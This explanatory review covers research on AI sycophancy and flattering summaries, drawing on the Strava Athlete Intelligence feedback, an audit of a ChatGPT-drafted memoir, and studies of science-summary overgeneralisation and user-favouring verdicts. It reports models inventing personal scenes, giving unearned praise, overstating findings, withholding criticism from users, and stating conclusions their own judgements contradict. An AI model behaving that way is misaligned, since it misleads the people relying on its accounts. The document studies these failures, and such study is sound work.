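# Sycophancy and user preference for flattering over accurate AI summaries

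## What counts as a flattering AI summary?

Sycophancy in AI is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user when the facts or good judgement do not warrant it. Researchers have studied it mostly in chatbots built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same models also summarise material such as articles, diaries and sports-watch data. Some of these summaries describe the reader, as Strava's AI comments on its users' workouts do, and these can flatter too. Whether a summary flatters is a separate question from whether people enjoy it, believe it or prefer it to an accurate one.

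In ordinary use, sycophancy means servile, insincere flattery in the hope of gain. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this meaning assumes a person with a motive. AI researchers have largely dropped the motive and use the word for a pattern in what a model writes, but they agree on little beyond that. Of the 70 papers reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 44 studied models openly giving way to a user's factual error, 12 studied open praise of the user, and only one studied subtler ways of affirming the user's competence, such as lowering the standard. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test and the least sycophantic on another because the tests count different behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats agreement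 with a false claim and direct praise of the user as separate behaviours.

A summary of someone's morning run rarely involves agreeing with a false claim, so a definition of sycophancy based on factual error fits it poorly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that does not require a false statement. It calls a response sycophantic when the user gives some cue (a belief, a preference, a view of themselves), the response moves towards that cue, and the shift sacrifices some evidence, correction or completeness. Politeness, warmth and fitting empathy do not qualify on their own, but groundless praise or leaving out a correction can.

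Their rule is hard to apply to summaries. A person who finishes a run and opens an app has often expressed no view, so there may be no cue, unless the wish to have done well counts as one. The term "flattering summary" avoids this difficulty. It means a generated account that presents the reader, or what the reader did, more favorably than the source material supports.

Summaries are usually judged by whether they are faithful, meaning that the source supports every statement in them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines a summary as "hallucinated" if it contains even one span of text that the source doesn't support. Faithfulness is different from truth. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of test cases for AI summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage containing the sentence "water is odorless" is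 correct about water but unfaithful to the passage.

### One run, five summaries

Suppose a runner, Dana, goes out for the first time in seven weeks after straining a calf. Her watch records 5 km in 41 minutes 20 seconds, with two walking breaks of two minutes each. Her last kilometre takes eight seconds less than her fourth. Her app's history shows that she used to cover the distance in about 31 minutes, and she has typed in a note about the calf. The app has nothing else to go on. A faithful summary might read:

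> You covered 5 km in 41:20, with two walking breaks of two minutes each. This was your first run in seven weeks, and about ten minutes slower than your usual 5 km before the calf injury. Your last kilometre was eight seconds quicker than your fourth.

If the first sentence leaves out the breaks and says only "You covered 5 km in 41:20", while the rest stays the same, every sentence is still true and supported by the source, so the summary still passes the test of faithfulness. Yet many readers will picture forty-one minutes of unbroken running, and anyone who plans next week's training on that basis may overwork the calf. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, use the term "context error" for wording that leads to a wrong inference because of the text around it. In their example, a basketball report describes a player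 "adding" points directly after a sentence about the opposing team, which implies that he plays for that team.

All summaries leave things out, but an omission is a fault when it changes the meaning of what remains. Such omissions are hard to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, they leave no wording to inspect. The researchers built 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without it, and tried to tell them apart automatically. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing method they tried, which looks only at the text, scored 0.64. Their own method altered the fact in the source and measured how much this lowered the probability a model assigned to the summary. It scored 0.83 at best, though a simpler version fell to about 0.6 once they corrected for the effect of changed wording alone.

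**Adding praise.** Suppose the summary includes the breaks again but ends with "What a superb comeback! You should be very proud." This is an evaluation, so no fact in the watch data could refute it, but it can still mislead. Dana may take it as a verdict on her recovery, and the data give no basis for deciding whether two walking breaks at this stage are good, ordinary or a warning sign. Praise can also be deserved. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic's automatic check for sycophancy in its Claude models assesses whether praise is "proportional to the merit of ideas", which is a fair test for runs as well.

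Specialists would probably notice the praise sooner than the missing breaks. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference shown only through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. For Dana's calf, though, the missing breaks are arguably more serious than the praise.

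**Exaggerating a real fact.** Dana's summary reads, "You stormed through the final kilometre, leaving your earlier pace in the dust." The final kilometre was eight seconds faster, which makes the exaggeration plausible. Researchers use "intrinsic hallucination" for content that misrepresents or contradicts the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a summary in which US regulators reject an Ebola vaccine that they approve in the source article. Dana's case is milder and harder to score, because there is no agreed threshold for how much faster a runner must go to have "stormed" through a kilometre.

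A flattering summary may invent a scene, such as "With rain in your face and the calf starting to tighten, you thought about turning back at the third kilometre. You kept going," when the runner's watch recorded no weather, pain or thoughts. This is "extrinsic hallucination", content that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. It is also called confabulation when a model produces it fluently and confidently to fill a gap in its input.

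It might have rained, though. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to mark only what was false in the world, so a lucky guess would pass. They thought this was closer to what users want. Under a standard that checks summaries only against the source, the rain is an error either way. Only Dana could confirm the tightening calf and the thought of turning back. Thomson and Reiter classed claims about players' worries as "not checkable". That whole category made up only 6 of the 418 errors in 21 basketball reports from the older systems they examined, compared with 184 wrong numbers.

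The praise, the exaggeration and the invented scene are all embellishment, which means adding drama, emotion, praise or detail that is not in the source. The version without the breaks flatters without adding anything. People treat their own stories similarly. Tversky and Marsh (2000) wrote in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, "We select, we omit, we exaggerate, we embellish, and we dramatize." In *Spinning the stories of our lives* (Marsh and Tversky, 2004), participants recorded how they told others about events in their lives, and labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted but only 42% as inaccurate. So tellers do not see a fair amount of distortion as error, and some readers may be as lenient with an app.

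### Warm words and accurate facts

Tone is a different matter from any of these changes. A summary can be friendly or flat, and either kind can be right or wrong about the run:

| | Accurate content | Inaccurate content |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm tone** | "Welcome back, Dana! You covered 5 km in 41:20, with two walking breaks." | "Welcome back, Dana! You ran the whole 5 km without a break." |
| **Plain tone** | "5 km, 41:20. Two walking breaks." | "5 km, 41:20. Continuous run." |

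The phrase "Welcome back" doesn't make the summary less accurate. "Continuous run" flatters Dana even though its wording isn't friendly, and she may find it easier to believe because it looks like an instrument reading.

Experiments do not always separate a friendly tone from agreement with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a study of advice on personal conflicts. For each of four conflicts, they prepared one reply that took the user's side and one that did not, then had a model rewrite both in the tone of a close friend without changing the content. The friendlier wording made no difference to participants' judgements of who was in the right, but it did affect how moral they thought the assistant was and whether they would use it again. By contrast, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed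 and Fain, 2026) compared an assistant instructed to be rigorous and skip unnecessary praise with others instructed to be warm and agreeable. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that any difference in ratings could come from the tone, the agreement, or both.

### What studies measure

"People prefer flattering AI" can mean several things, depending on what the researchers asked. Put to Dana, the main measures would look like this:

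| Measure | The question for Dana | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Was the summary pleasant to read? | Whether she believes it |
| Satisfaction | Are you satisfied with it overall? | Which part of it pleased her |
| Perceived quality | How good is this summary? | Whether she noticed any errors |
| Trust in the assistant | Is the app dependable? Is it honest? | Whether she believes this particular summary |
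| Belief in the text | Is it true that you ran without a break? | Whether her belief is correct |
| Actual accuracy | None: someone compares the text with the record | What she thinks of it |

Liking a summary, being satisfied with it, rating its quality highly and being willing to use the product again are all forms of approval. Factual trust is believing that the text is true. Dana could enjoy the scene in the rain and give it full marks for quality, but remember that the day was dry and trust the app a little less afterward.

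Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. Naveed and Fain's item on trust, "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM", covers both the text and its reasoning. Cheng and colleagues used a scale about the assistant's character, with one group of traits for competence (dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) and another for morality (such as moral, truthful and considerate). Someone can find an assistant considerate and still doubt what it has just said.

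Different aspects of sycophancy can relate differently to trust. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had participants read conversations between a chatbot and another person, then rate the chatbot on sycophancy, trust, enjoyment, information quality and intention to use it. In two samples of nearly 300 people each, flattery and eagerness to please went with lower trust (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Enthusiasm went with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25), and uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. A single sycophancy score would have hidden these differences. Participants were judging flattery aimed at someone else, which may have made it easier to see through.

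Users can also give a less accurate assistant higher ratings. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's rigorous assistant still ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, against 59.6% for the default assistant, which was the same model with no added instructions. Participants who discussed policy questions with the two assistants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the rigorous one and 4.41 for the default. This doesn't show that they preferred false answers, because the accuracy figures come from a factual quiz, while the ratings come from conversations about matters such as the four-day week, which had no answer key.

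### Who can check the summary

Dana can check a claim that she ran without a break against her own memory, and the invented rain should be even easier to catch. She cannot check everything this way, because hardly anyone remembers an eight-second difference between two kilometres.

Memory is also a less stable record than the watch. Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight*, gave 63 students a comic story about a bartender's hectic night. One group retold it three times to amuse, another retold it three times to be accurate, and a third did not retell it. When all of them later wrote down exactly what they had read, as best they could, those who had practised accuracy recalled the most events and exaggerated least. The groups did not differ on a test that only required them to recognise events from the story. If Dana has spent the evening telling friends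 about her heroic return, her memory may be a poor check on a summary that describes one. *Defending the narrative self*, however, argues that memory can be selective and reconstructive without being false for that reason.

Readers usually can't check a summary of outside material, such as a news story or a report, against their own memory, and they have often turned to the summary to avoid reading the original. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries from 27 models for framing, the way selective emphasis and omission steer how a reader interprets events. It found that the AI summaries often had more framing than ones written by people. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that the most common cause by far was missing background, which readers have no reason to notice is missing if they never knew it.

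The same text can fall on either side of this line, depending on who reads it. If Dana forwards the version without the walking breaks to her physiotherapist, the physiotherapist won't know what is missing, although Dana does.

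## How far do AI accounts of a person's life depart from the facts?

The most detailed evidence comes from a single page-a-day gift book, described in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026). Renze drafted the book, about her own life, with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. It had 366 first-person entries of about 540 words, each built around a remembered scene and a lesson. Before assembling the final edition, she had every scene checked against the records of her life, and 12 of the 366 matched.

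The models received little information about her. For each entry they were given a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not her two memoirs, her talks or her published writing. They may have picked up other details from earlier in the chats or from their training, since some entries named her real employers.

### The four verdicts

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude checked the scenes in July 2026. They gave each scene one of four verdicts after comparing it with the memoirs, 353,000 words of Renze's writing and talks, a record of her speaking engagements, a dated music catalogue and some web pages.

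| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record confirms the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record connects to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The verified scenes were mostly public facts about her career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years.

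Some of the false claims came up repeatedly, and several look like distortions of something real. Renze once lived in an RV at Disney World, and one entry includes an "RV trip to Disney with the kids", though she has no children. She lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and in other entries she sails across oceans. The record includes a serious car accident in her teens, but in the book a car hits her as an adult.

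Few of the contradicted entries are plain flattery. Most are embellishment, because they add drama whether or not it makes her look good. The ocean crossings make her seem more adventurous than she was, and other entries inflate her role at Evernote, according to the audit. But in others she is in a hospital bed, overeats at Thanksgiving, or still has "Learn Spanish" on her to-do list after three years.

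### Why 96.7% failed does not mean 96.7% false

Renze groups the weak, unverified and contradicted days as "verification failures", which gives 354 days, or 96.7%. A scene fails if the record doesn't confirm it, and most of anyone's life leaves no record. She may well have cried over a deadline at two in the morning, as one entry describes, without writing it down. The record disproves something in only 19 entries.

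That 5.2% is a poor estimate of how much is false, though, because archives can't be used to disprove a private moment that nobody wrote about. The true share must lie between the two figures, probably much closer to the higher one, since models with so few facts were very unlikely to guess private scenes correctly.

The verdicts are less reliable than the percentages make them look. Two more AI raters, from a different model family, each judged whether a scene was verified for a sample of 60 days. One agreed with the original audit on 57 days and the other on 59. But the samples contained only three and one verified days, so a rater who failed every entry without reading it would have agreed just as often.

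Agreement on all four categories was weaker, at 38 and 49 days out of 60. For example, the original auditor found no anchor for the claim "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks," while both re-raters counted Evernote as a real setting. One re-rater also put six days in the contradicted category, where the original auditor had put two. In a later blind rating of 60 of the original entries, 43 were rated as having no anchor and only 16 as having a real setting, which reverses the balance in the full audit. So the claim that the book mostly placed real people and places in invented scenes depends heavily on who did the rating.

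The audit also covers only Renze, its author, and she ruled on just four disputed points herself. She has withheld the entries for privacy, so outsiders can count the verdicts again but can't rejudge the scenes. The most useful check is for Renze to read a sample and mark what actually happened, which only she can do. She lists a blinded human check as future work.

### What changed when the model had the records

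In August 2026 Renze repeated the exercise on 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each received the same template, sample entries and quotations as the 2025 models. In a third version, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and was told to use only what the excerpts supported, to say when it lacked information, and not to invent people or events. Using records this way is called grounding.

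| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no records | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no records | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with records | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 83.3% |

The prompt made the 100% figures almost inevitable. It asked for a personal anecdote but supplied almost no personal facts, so a model could pass only by luck or by reusing information about Renze from its training data. The result shows that the newer models still produced entries when they lacked the facts to support them, but it gives little evidence of how they treat facts they do have.

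The 83.3% is harder to interpret, and it probably understates what grounding can do. The excerpts came from a simple keyword search, which took up to six words from the day's quotation and found the passages in her records that contained most of them. A quotation about patience would return passages mentioning patience, whether or not they told a story. The raters judged each entry from excerpts found the same way, so they could miss a true scene that was recorded elsewhere. They also had instructions to mark an entry "unverified" if it made no checkable claim. If a model followed its instructions, said it had no suitable story and wrote only a reflection, its entry would therefore have been marked unverified. Renze does not report how many of the 24 unverified entries were like this.

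Other systems that start from full material do much better. The autobiography tool *StorySage* (2025) interviews people before writing. It introduced no inaccurate memories in its user study, though users noticed adjectives and emotions they had never shared. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) checked 41,331 summaries made by three web browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% could not be confirmed from it. These are percentages of sentences, while Renze's are percentages of whole scenes, so the two are not comparable. But the kinds of error differed. A close reading of 90 summaries found mostly loose wording and added background, and rarely anything wholly made up.

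### Overstatement with the full source available

A model can overstate a source's claims even when it has the source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They checked whether the summaries broadened results by applying a finding about particular patients to a whole category of people, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

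Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries of those abstracts usually contained more, and for most models a request to avoid inaccuracies made things worse:

| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | Same, told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
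| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Specialists writing for other specialists set a high standard, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

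The standard is strict enough that changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, though many editors would accept the change. The researchers also didn't ask whether other evidence might justify a broader claim. But the dropped limits can matter. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

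The newest models in this study date from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), tested how newer models rate broad scientific statements, not how they write summaries. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, drafts by GPT and Gemini models often described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing".

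*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), the most recent related evidence, tested whether models would report that a research question was still open. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of 40 questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8% of the time. The models' answers also overstated what related papers had established, though the same models recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check the papers separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but had larger gaps between those judgements and what they reported. The study tested answers to questions rather than summaries of a supplied text, but its results give little reason to expect overstatement to disappear as models improve.

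### Does the account lean towards the person who asks?

The cleanest test of whether a model favours its user comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), which wrote up 60 disputes over things like shared flats, loans and inheritances. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to choose a side. The researchers varied only the order and which side was labelled as the user's.

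A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user on average, but it favoured the other side in a minority of disputes. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and became biased against the user. Missing information cannot explain the bias, since the facts stayed the same whichever side the user was on. But the models gave one-word verdicts, and a summary can be biased in many more ways.

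Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared seven models' longer responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post was presented first as a stranger's story and then as a message from the user. When the models addressed the user, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the criticisms they had made of the stranger. Part of this gap may exist because the stranger's version came with a request to evaluate the behaviour, while the user's version came with no request. A sympathetic reply to someone who hasn't asked for a verdict is not obviously a failure of honesty. Their comparison of emotional states avoids this problem, because the user's message stayed the same and only the background information changed. Most models became even less critical when told how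 the user had been feeling, especially when the user was lonely or distressed.

Researchers have studied summaries of documents less. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings for a judge, a prosecutor, an attorney for one side, or no stated reader. The prompts for attorneys asked for arguments that supported the client, so some of the slant came from following instructions. Even so, the choice of facts barely shifted. Summaries for defence attorneys included helpful facts at a rate one to four percentage points higher than unhelpful ones, depending on which model did the scoring. Summaries for no stated reader leaned towards the defence by nearly five points.

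Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much bigger difference. They judged that every defence summary they read from OpenAI's o1 model favoured the defence, while fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries did. The sample was small, with only five criminal cases. The bigger difference may mean that the slant lay in the framing and order of the arguments, which a count of included facts would miss.

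Legal advice produces a related problem. According to *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems acting as lawyers, a model can start from the client's version of events and use real legal knowledge to defend it. The resulting memo looks professional and covers what the client said, but leaves disputed claims uncorrected. Because the model has little besides the client's story, it is hard to tell whether it is deferring to the client or lacks the evidence to correct them.

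None of these experiments had a model summarise the same document neutrally while changing only who was asking. Christian and Mazor's method would work for this test if the model summarised each quarrel instead of picking a winner. So far, the evidence that AI takes the user's side is much stronger for verdicts and advice than for summaries.

### What causes the embellishment?

**Missing information** is the most visible cause of inaccuracy in Renze's book. A model asked to write a scene it has no record of will either decline or make one up. Giving GPT-5.4 the records raised the number of verified scenes from none to ten, which supports this explanation. But that version also included instructions to admit ignorance and avoid invention, which may account for some of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require testing the records and the instructions each on their own.

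Missing information can't explain the broader claims in the science summaries, because the model had the whole text. Shortening could explain some of them, since qualifications are easy to cut, but not every model that shortened the abstracts made them broader overall. On a plain request, Claude 2 broadened 10 of 200 and narrowed 13, while ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 and narrowed 3. Zyskind's result also suggests that ignorance isn't the cause, since the models could usually identify the overstatements in their own answers.

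A model asked for an inspiring page might exaggerate, as people do when they retell a story to entertain. Renze's experiment cannot test this because every version used the same template, which called for an anecdote and a lesson. One could test it by giving one model the same records twice, asking once for a plain log and once for an inspiring page.

The browser study shows that models don't add drama to everything they summarise. Xia and colleagues found that anger fell in the summaries of 56.1% of angry articles and appeared in the summaries of only 2.3% of the others. The gap was smaller for fear, which fell for 21.2% of fearful articles and appeared for 11.7% of the others. This is only a hint that the request matters, because news summaries and gift books also differ in many other ways.

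The third possible explanation is training for approval, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. They also suggest that models may learn to overgeneralise from scientists, who often do so in their own papers. They support the training explanation by noting that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, broadened findings less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, and preview models have usually had such training too. Anthropic also trains Claude on preference data, yet the Claude models stayed closest to their sources. If approval training does cause overgeneralisation, its effect must depend on what the raters reward. None of these studies compares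 the same model's summaries before and after such training.

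## How do people react when AI embellishes their own experience?

Training for approval can encourage embellishment only if people approve of embellished accounts. When the account describes their own experience, some people feel encouraged by a kinder or grander version of events, others feel misrepresented, and quite a few feel both about the same text. Most of the evidence comes from forum posts, interviews and small user studies, which are better at showing what people object to than how many object.

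### Praise after every workout

Strava is a fitness app with more than 180 million registered users, who log their runs and rides and comment on each other's. In October 2024 the company gave paying subscribers Athlete Intelligence, which uses generative AI to write a short summary of each workout and compare it with the athlete's previous month on measures such as pace, heart rate and elevation. Strava advertised "simple, personalized insights and guidance" for athletes at every level. Praise was part of the product from the start. Clarke, in *Don't know what to do with all the metrics*, listed "motivational praise to celebrate your wins" among its features. The summary appeared automatically below the workout's distance and pace unless the user switched the feature off.

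*Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues, 2026) examined how people discussed the feature on r/Strava, a Reddit forum with over 196,000 members. A search for 24 terms, from "Athlete Intelligence" to general ones like "AI coaching", found 297 threads and 5,692 comments, posted by 2,611 people between 3 October 2024 and 25 March 2025. Three researchers labelled the same 50 posts independently, compared their labels, and then divided the threads between them. They condensed 76 descriptive labels into 53 and grouped these into four "tensions", meaning recurring mismatches between the summaries and the athletes' own understanding of their training.

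The summaries compared speeds but took little account of hills, wind or the purpose of a session, so a mountain biker read after every ride that it was "slower than your weekly average". They also commented on one session at a time, while users wanted to know about their long-term training, for example whether they were building up their mileage too fast. The upbeat tone clashed with how people felt after a bad day. The summaries also used the same voice for beginners and experienced athletes, although the two groups wanted different things from it.

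Only part of this concerns flattery. Many users were angry because a summary had called them slow, and one complained that a run now ended with "a lecture from a bot". Praise and criticism went wrong for much the same reason, since neither reflected the athlete's goal. A recovery session is supposed to be slow, so criticizing its pace makes as little sense as celebrating it.

The unearned praise could be comic, as when one user reported being told "smashed it, mate" after a recovery walk. For others it was closer to an insult. One user, unable to run after shoulder surgery, was congratulated for having "crushed" a pace that reflected limited mobility. Accurate wording could also hurt. A marathon runner who had narrowly missed a target time described the words "just shy" as "salting the wound".

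Repetition made the praise meaningless to some users. One liked the positivity at first, but then realised that it was "always going to be positive, regardless of how bad I am". Users can't learn anything about a workout from praise that follows every workout, good or bad. They only notice this after several workouts, so an experiment that shows people a single summary would miss the effect. Another user grew so tired of the word "crush" that they turned the feature off. Someone else called encouragement from "computer code" insulting in principle, and better-judged praise would presumably not have changed their mind.

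Some people tested how much substance the AI's comments had by giving their workouts absurd titles, then posted the results. One person claimed to have gotten a lift on Tom Cruise's motorcycle, and the AI still commented that they were a little slow.

Other users welcomed the encouragement. "No real humans comment on my activities, bot bro feels nice," wrote one. Another, who had little social support, said the feature worked for them, though they felt it sounded "really pathetic" to say so. Both seem to have valued the attention, and neither comment suggests that the writer took the praise for an expert assessment. An accurate AI comment might have provided that attention just as well.

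Shalawadi and colleagues link the positive reactions to novices and isolated users, and the irritation to experienced athletes who found the praise patronising. They base this on how people presented themselves in their posts, and the forum may have exaggerated the pattern. When one user defended the feature, another replied, "I'm guessing you're new to structured training?" Experienced athletes who enjoy the summaries may keep quiet to avoid being taken for beginners.

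### Was the problem framing or error?

Shalawadi and colleagues conclude that how a summary framed people's activity caused more conflict than factual mistakes did. The runner who went uphill really was slower than usual, but complained that the comment treated this as a shortcoming.

This finding reflects what people chose to discuss. The researchers analysed posts without access to the workout records, so they could not say how often the summaries were wrong or how many errors passed unnoticed. Some summaries did contain flattering errors. A rider quoted in Cycling Weekly's *Strava says its new AI feature is 'not a novelty'* received credit for a "personal best average speed" on a ride that was 2 km/h slower than usual. The rider caught the mistake because they knew their usual speed. A less experienced cyclist might have been pleased with the summary and had no reason to complain on Reddit.

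The sample leans towards critics in other ways too. People often go to forums to vent, as Shalawadi and colleagues acknowledge, and the feature was open only to paying subscribers, who tend to be more serious athletes. The researchers write that "most" users found the summaries did not match their experience, but this is an interpretation of the threads, not a count of Strava's customers.

Strava, by contrast, said that more than 80% of the subscribers it polled called Athlete Intelligence "very helpful", and gave this as its reason for ending the trial period (Kowatek, 2025). This could be consistent with the complaints if most subscribers are satisfied and an irritated minority posts a lot. Strava has a commercial interest in the figure, and its meaning depends on whom the company polled. A "very helpful" rating also doesn't show whether subscribers liked the praise, since they may have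 liked the comparisons with earlier runs and ignored the compliments.

The app's feedback form also didn't separate whether users liked a summary from whether it was accurate. Users could rate a summary as very helpful, somewhat helpful, unhelpful or offensive, but not as inaccurate, so a cyclist who enjoyed reading about a false personal best would have been counted as satisfied.

### A kinder version of a stressful event

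Strava's summaries comment on the athlete from outside, whereas *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied AI text written as if by the person it described. Twenty-eight participants each described a recent stressful experience, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each description in the first person.

The rewriting used cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh interpretations of an event with more balanced ones. The model identified the writer's thoughts, emotions and likely distortions, challenged the unhelpful patterns, and wrote a more constructive version that linked the writer's actions to their values. Participants saw only the finished text.

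Reframing is not always flattery. A friend or therapist might reasonably question the judgement "I'm a complete failure" while accepting the fact "I missed the deadline". Yang and colleagues distinguish reframing from sycophancy because a sycophantic model would go along with the user's negative thoughts. But some of the rewritten texts also embellished the writers' experiences by adding resolutions and feelings they had not expressed.

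Participants rated their emotions and their own text before seeing the new version, then rated their emotions and the new text afterwards.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Participants who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 1–5 | −0.61 | 60.7% |
| Emotional intensity | 1–10 | −1.39 | 75.0% |
| Positive emotions | 1–5 | +0.05 | 32.1% |
| Text reflects the self I aspire to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 53.6% |
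| Text reflects my current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 67.9% |
| Ownership of the text | 1–5 | −1.93 | 78.6% |

On average, participants felt less bad afterwards but hardly any more positive. The rewritten text described someone closer to who they wanted to be but further from who they thought they were. It served what psychologists call self-enhancement, the wish to be seen favourably, at the expense of self-verification, the wish to be seen as one already sees oneself.

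The size of these changes is hard to interpret, especially for ownership. Participants first rated a text they had written themselves minutes earlier, so their ownership ratings probably started near the top of the scale. Any rewrite by someone else, even a faithful one, would have lowered them. The same applies, less strongly, to the question about the current self.

The emotional benefit is uncertain for a different reason. Every participant received a reframed text, so there was no control group. Participants first rated their feelings just after writing about something stressful, and those feelings might have eased anyway within a few minutes or after rereading their own words. A comparison group that received a plain, faithful summary of their writing would have helped with both problems.

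The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were graduate students, none was over 34, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. They used the tool only once, in the summer of 2024, so the study cannot show whether they would have tired of the kinder version, as some Strava users tired of its praise.

### What the participants rejected

After giving their ratings, participants went through the new text aloud, highlighting, crossing out and rewriting parts of it. Their comments are more informative than the scores because they show which changes people minded.

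One participant objected to a sentence in which they "commit" to embracing their unique identity and values. It expressed a certainty they didn't have and wouldn't have felt confident saying out loud, though they didn't dispute the ideal. Another corrected a passage about spending five enjoyable hours catching up with someone, because the model had misinterpreted what they wrote. A third, who felt cut off from the academic community, disliked the tone of a sentence about reconnecting through online forums and local meetups. A fourth dismissed a line about breaking tasks into smaller goals as the usual advice.

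Only the correction about the five hours is clearly a matter of fact. The sentence about commitment attributes a state of mind to the writer, which nobody else could check. Faithfulness tests that compare a summary with its source could flag the commitment as unsupported, but they would not flag the tone of the sentence about forums and meetups.

Some participants felt that the rewrite had damaged the story. One had described her worry in detail, up to the last moment, and found it reduced to "Oh, it had a happy ending." She had wanted to keep what she called the "jagged parts"; without them, her experience looked better but less like her own.

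The optimism could make people feel worse. A participant whose visa status kept him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected and supported. He called this "empty talk" and said the text made him feel inadequate because it implied he should take steps he couldn't take. Another said the excessive positivity made their "dark side seem even darker".

Others found the same kind of text useful. One woman said it didn't remove her stress but softened her self-criticism. Another participant read the new version aloud, heard it as a promise to themselves, and felt moved to act on it. These readers saw the gap between the text and their present self as a goal, while the man with the visa problem felt it as a reproach. The amount of praise probably mattered less than how far away the better self seemed and whether the person had any way to reach it.

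The participant who refused to "commit" also loved the model's use of "often" when it restated one of their feelings. They were amazed at how well the word captured a grey area that a flat statement would have missed, and said that it made them feel heard. The restatement exaggerated nothing, and the participant seemed to value its careful qualifier, of the kind that models tend to drop when they summarise science, more than the inspiring sentence.

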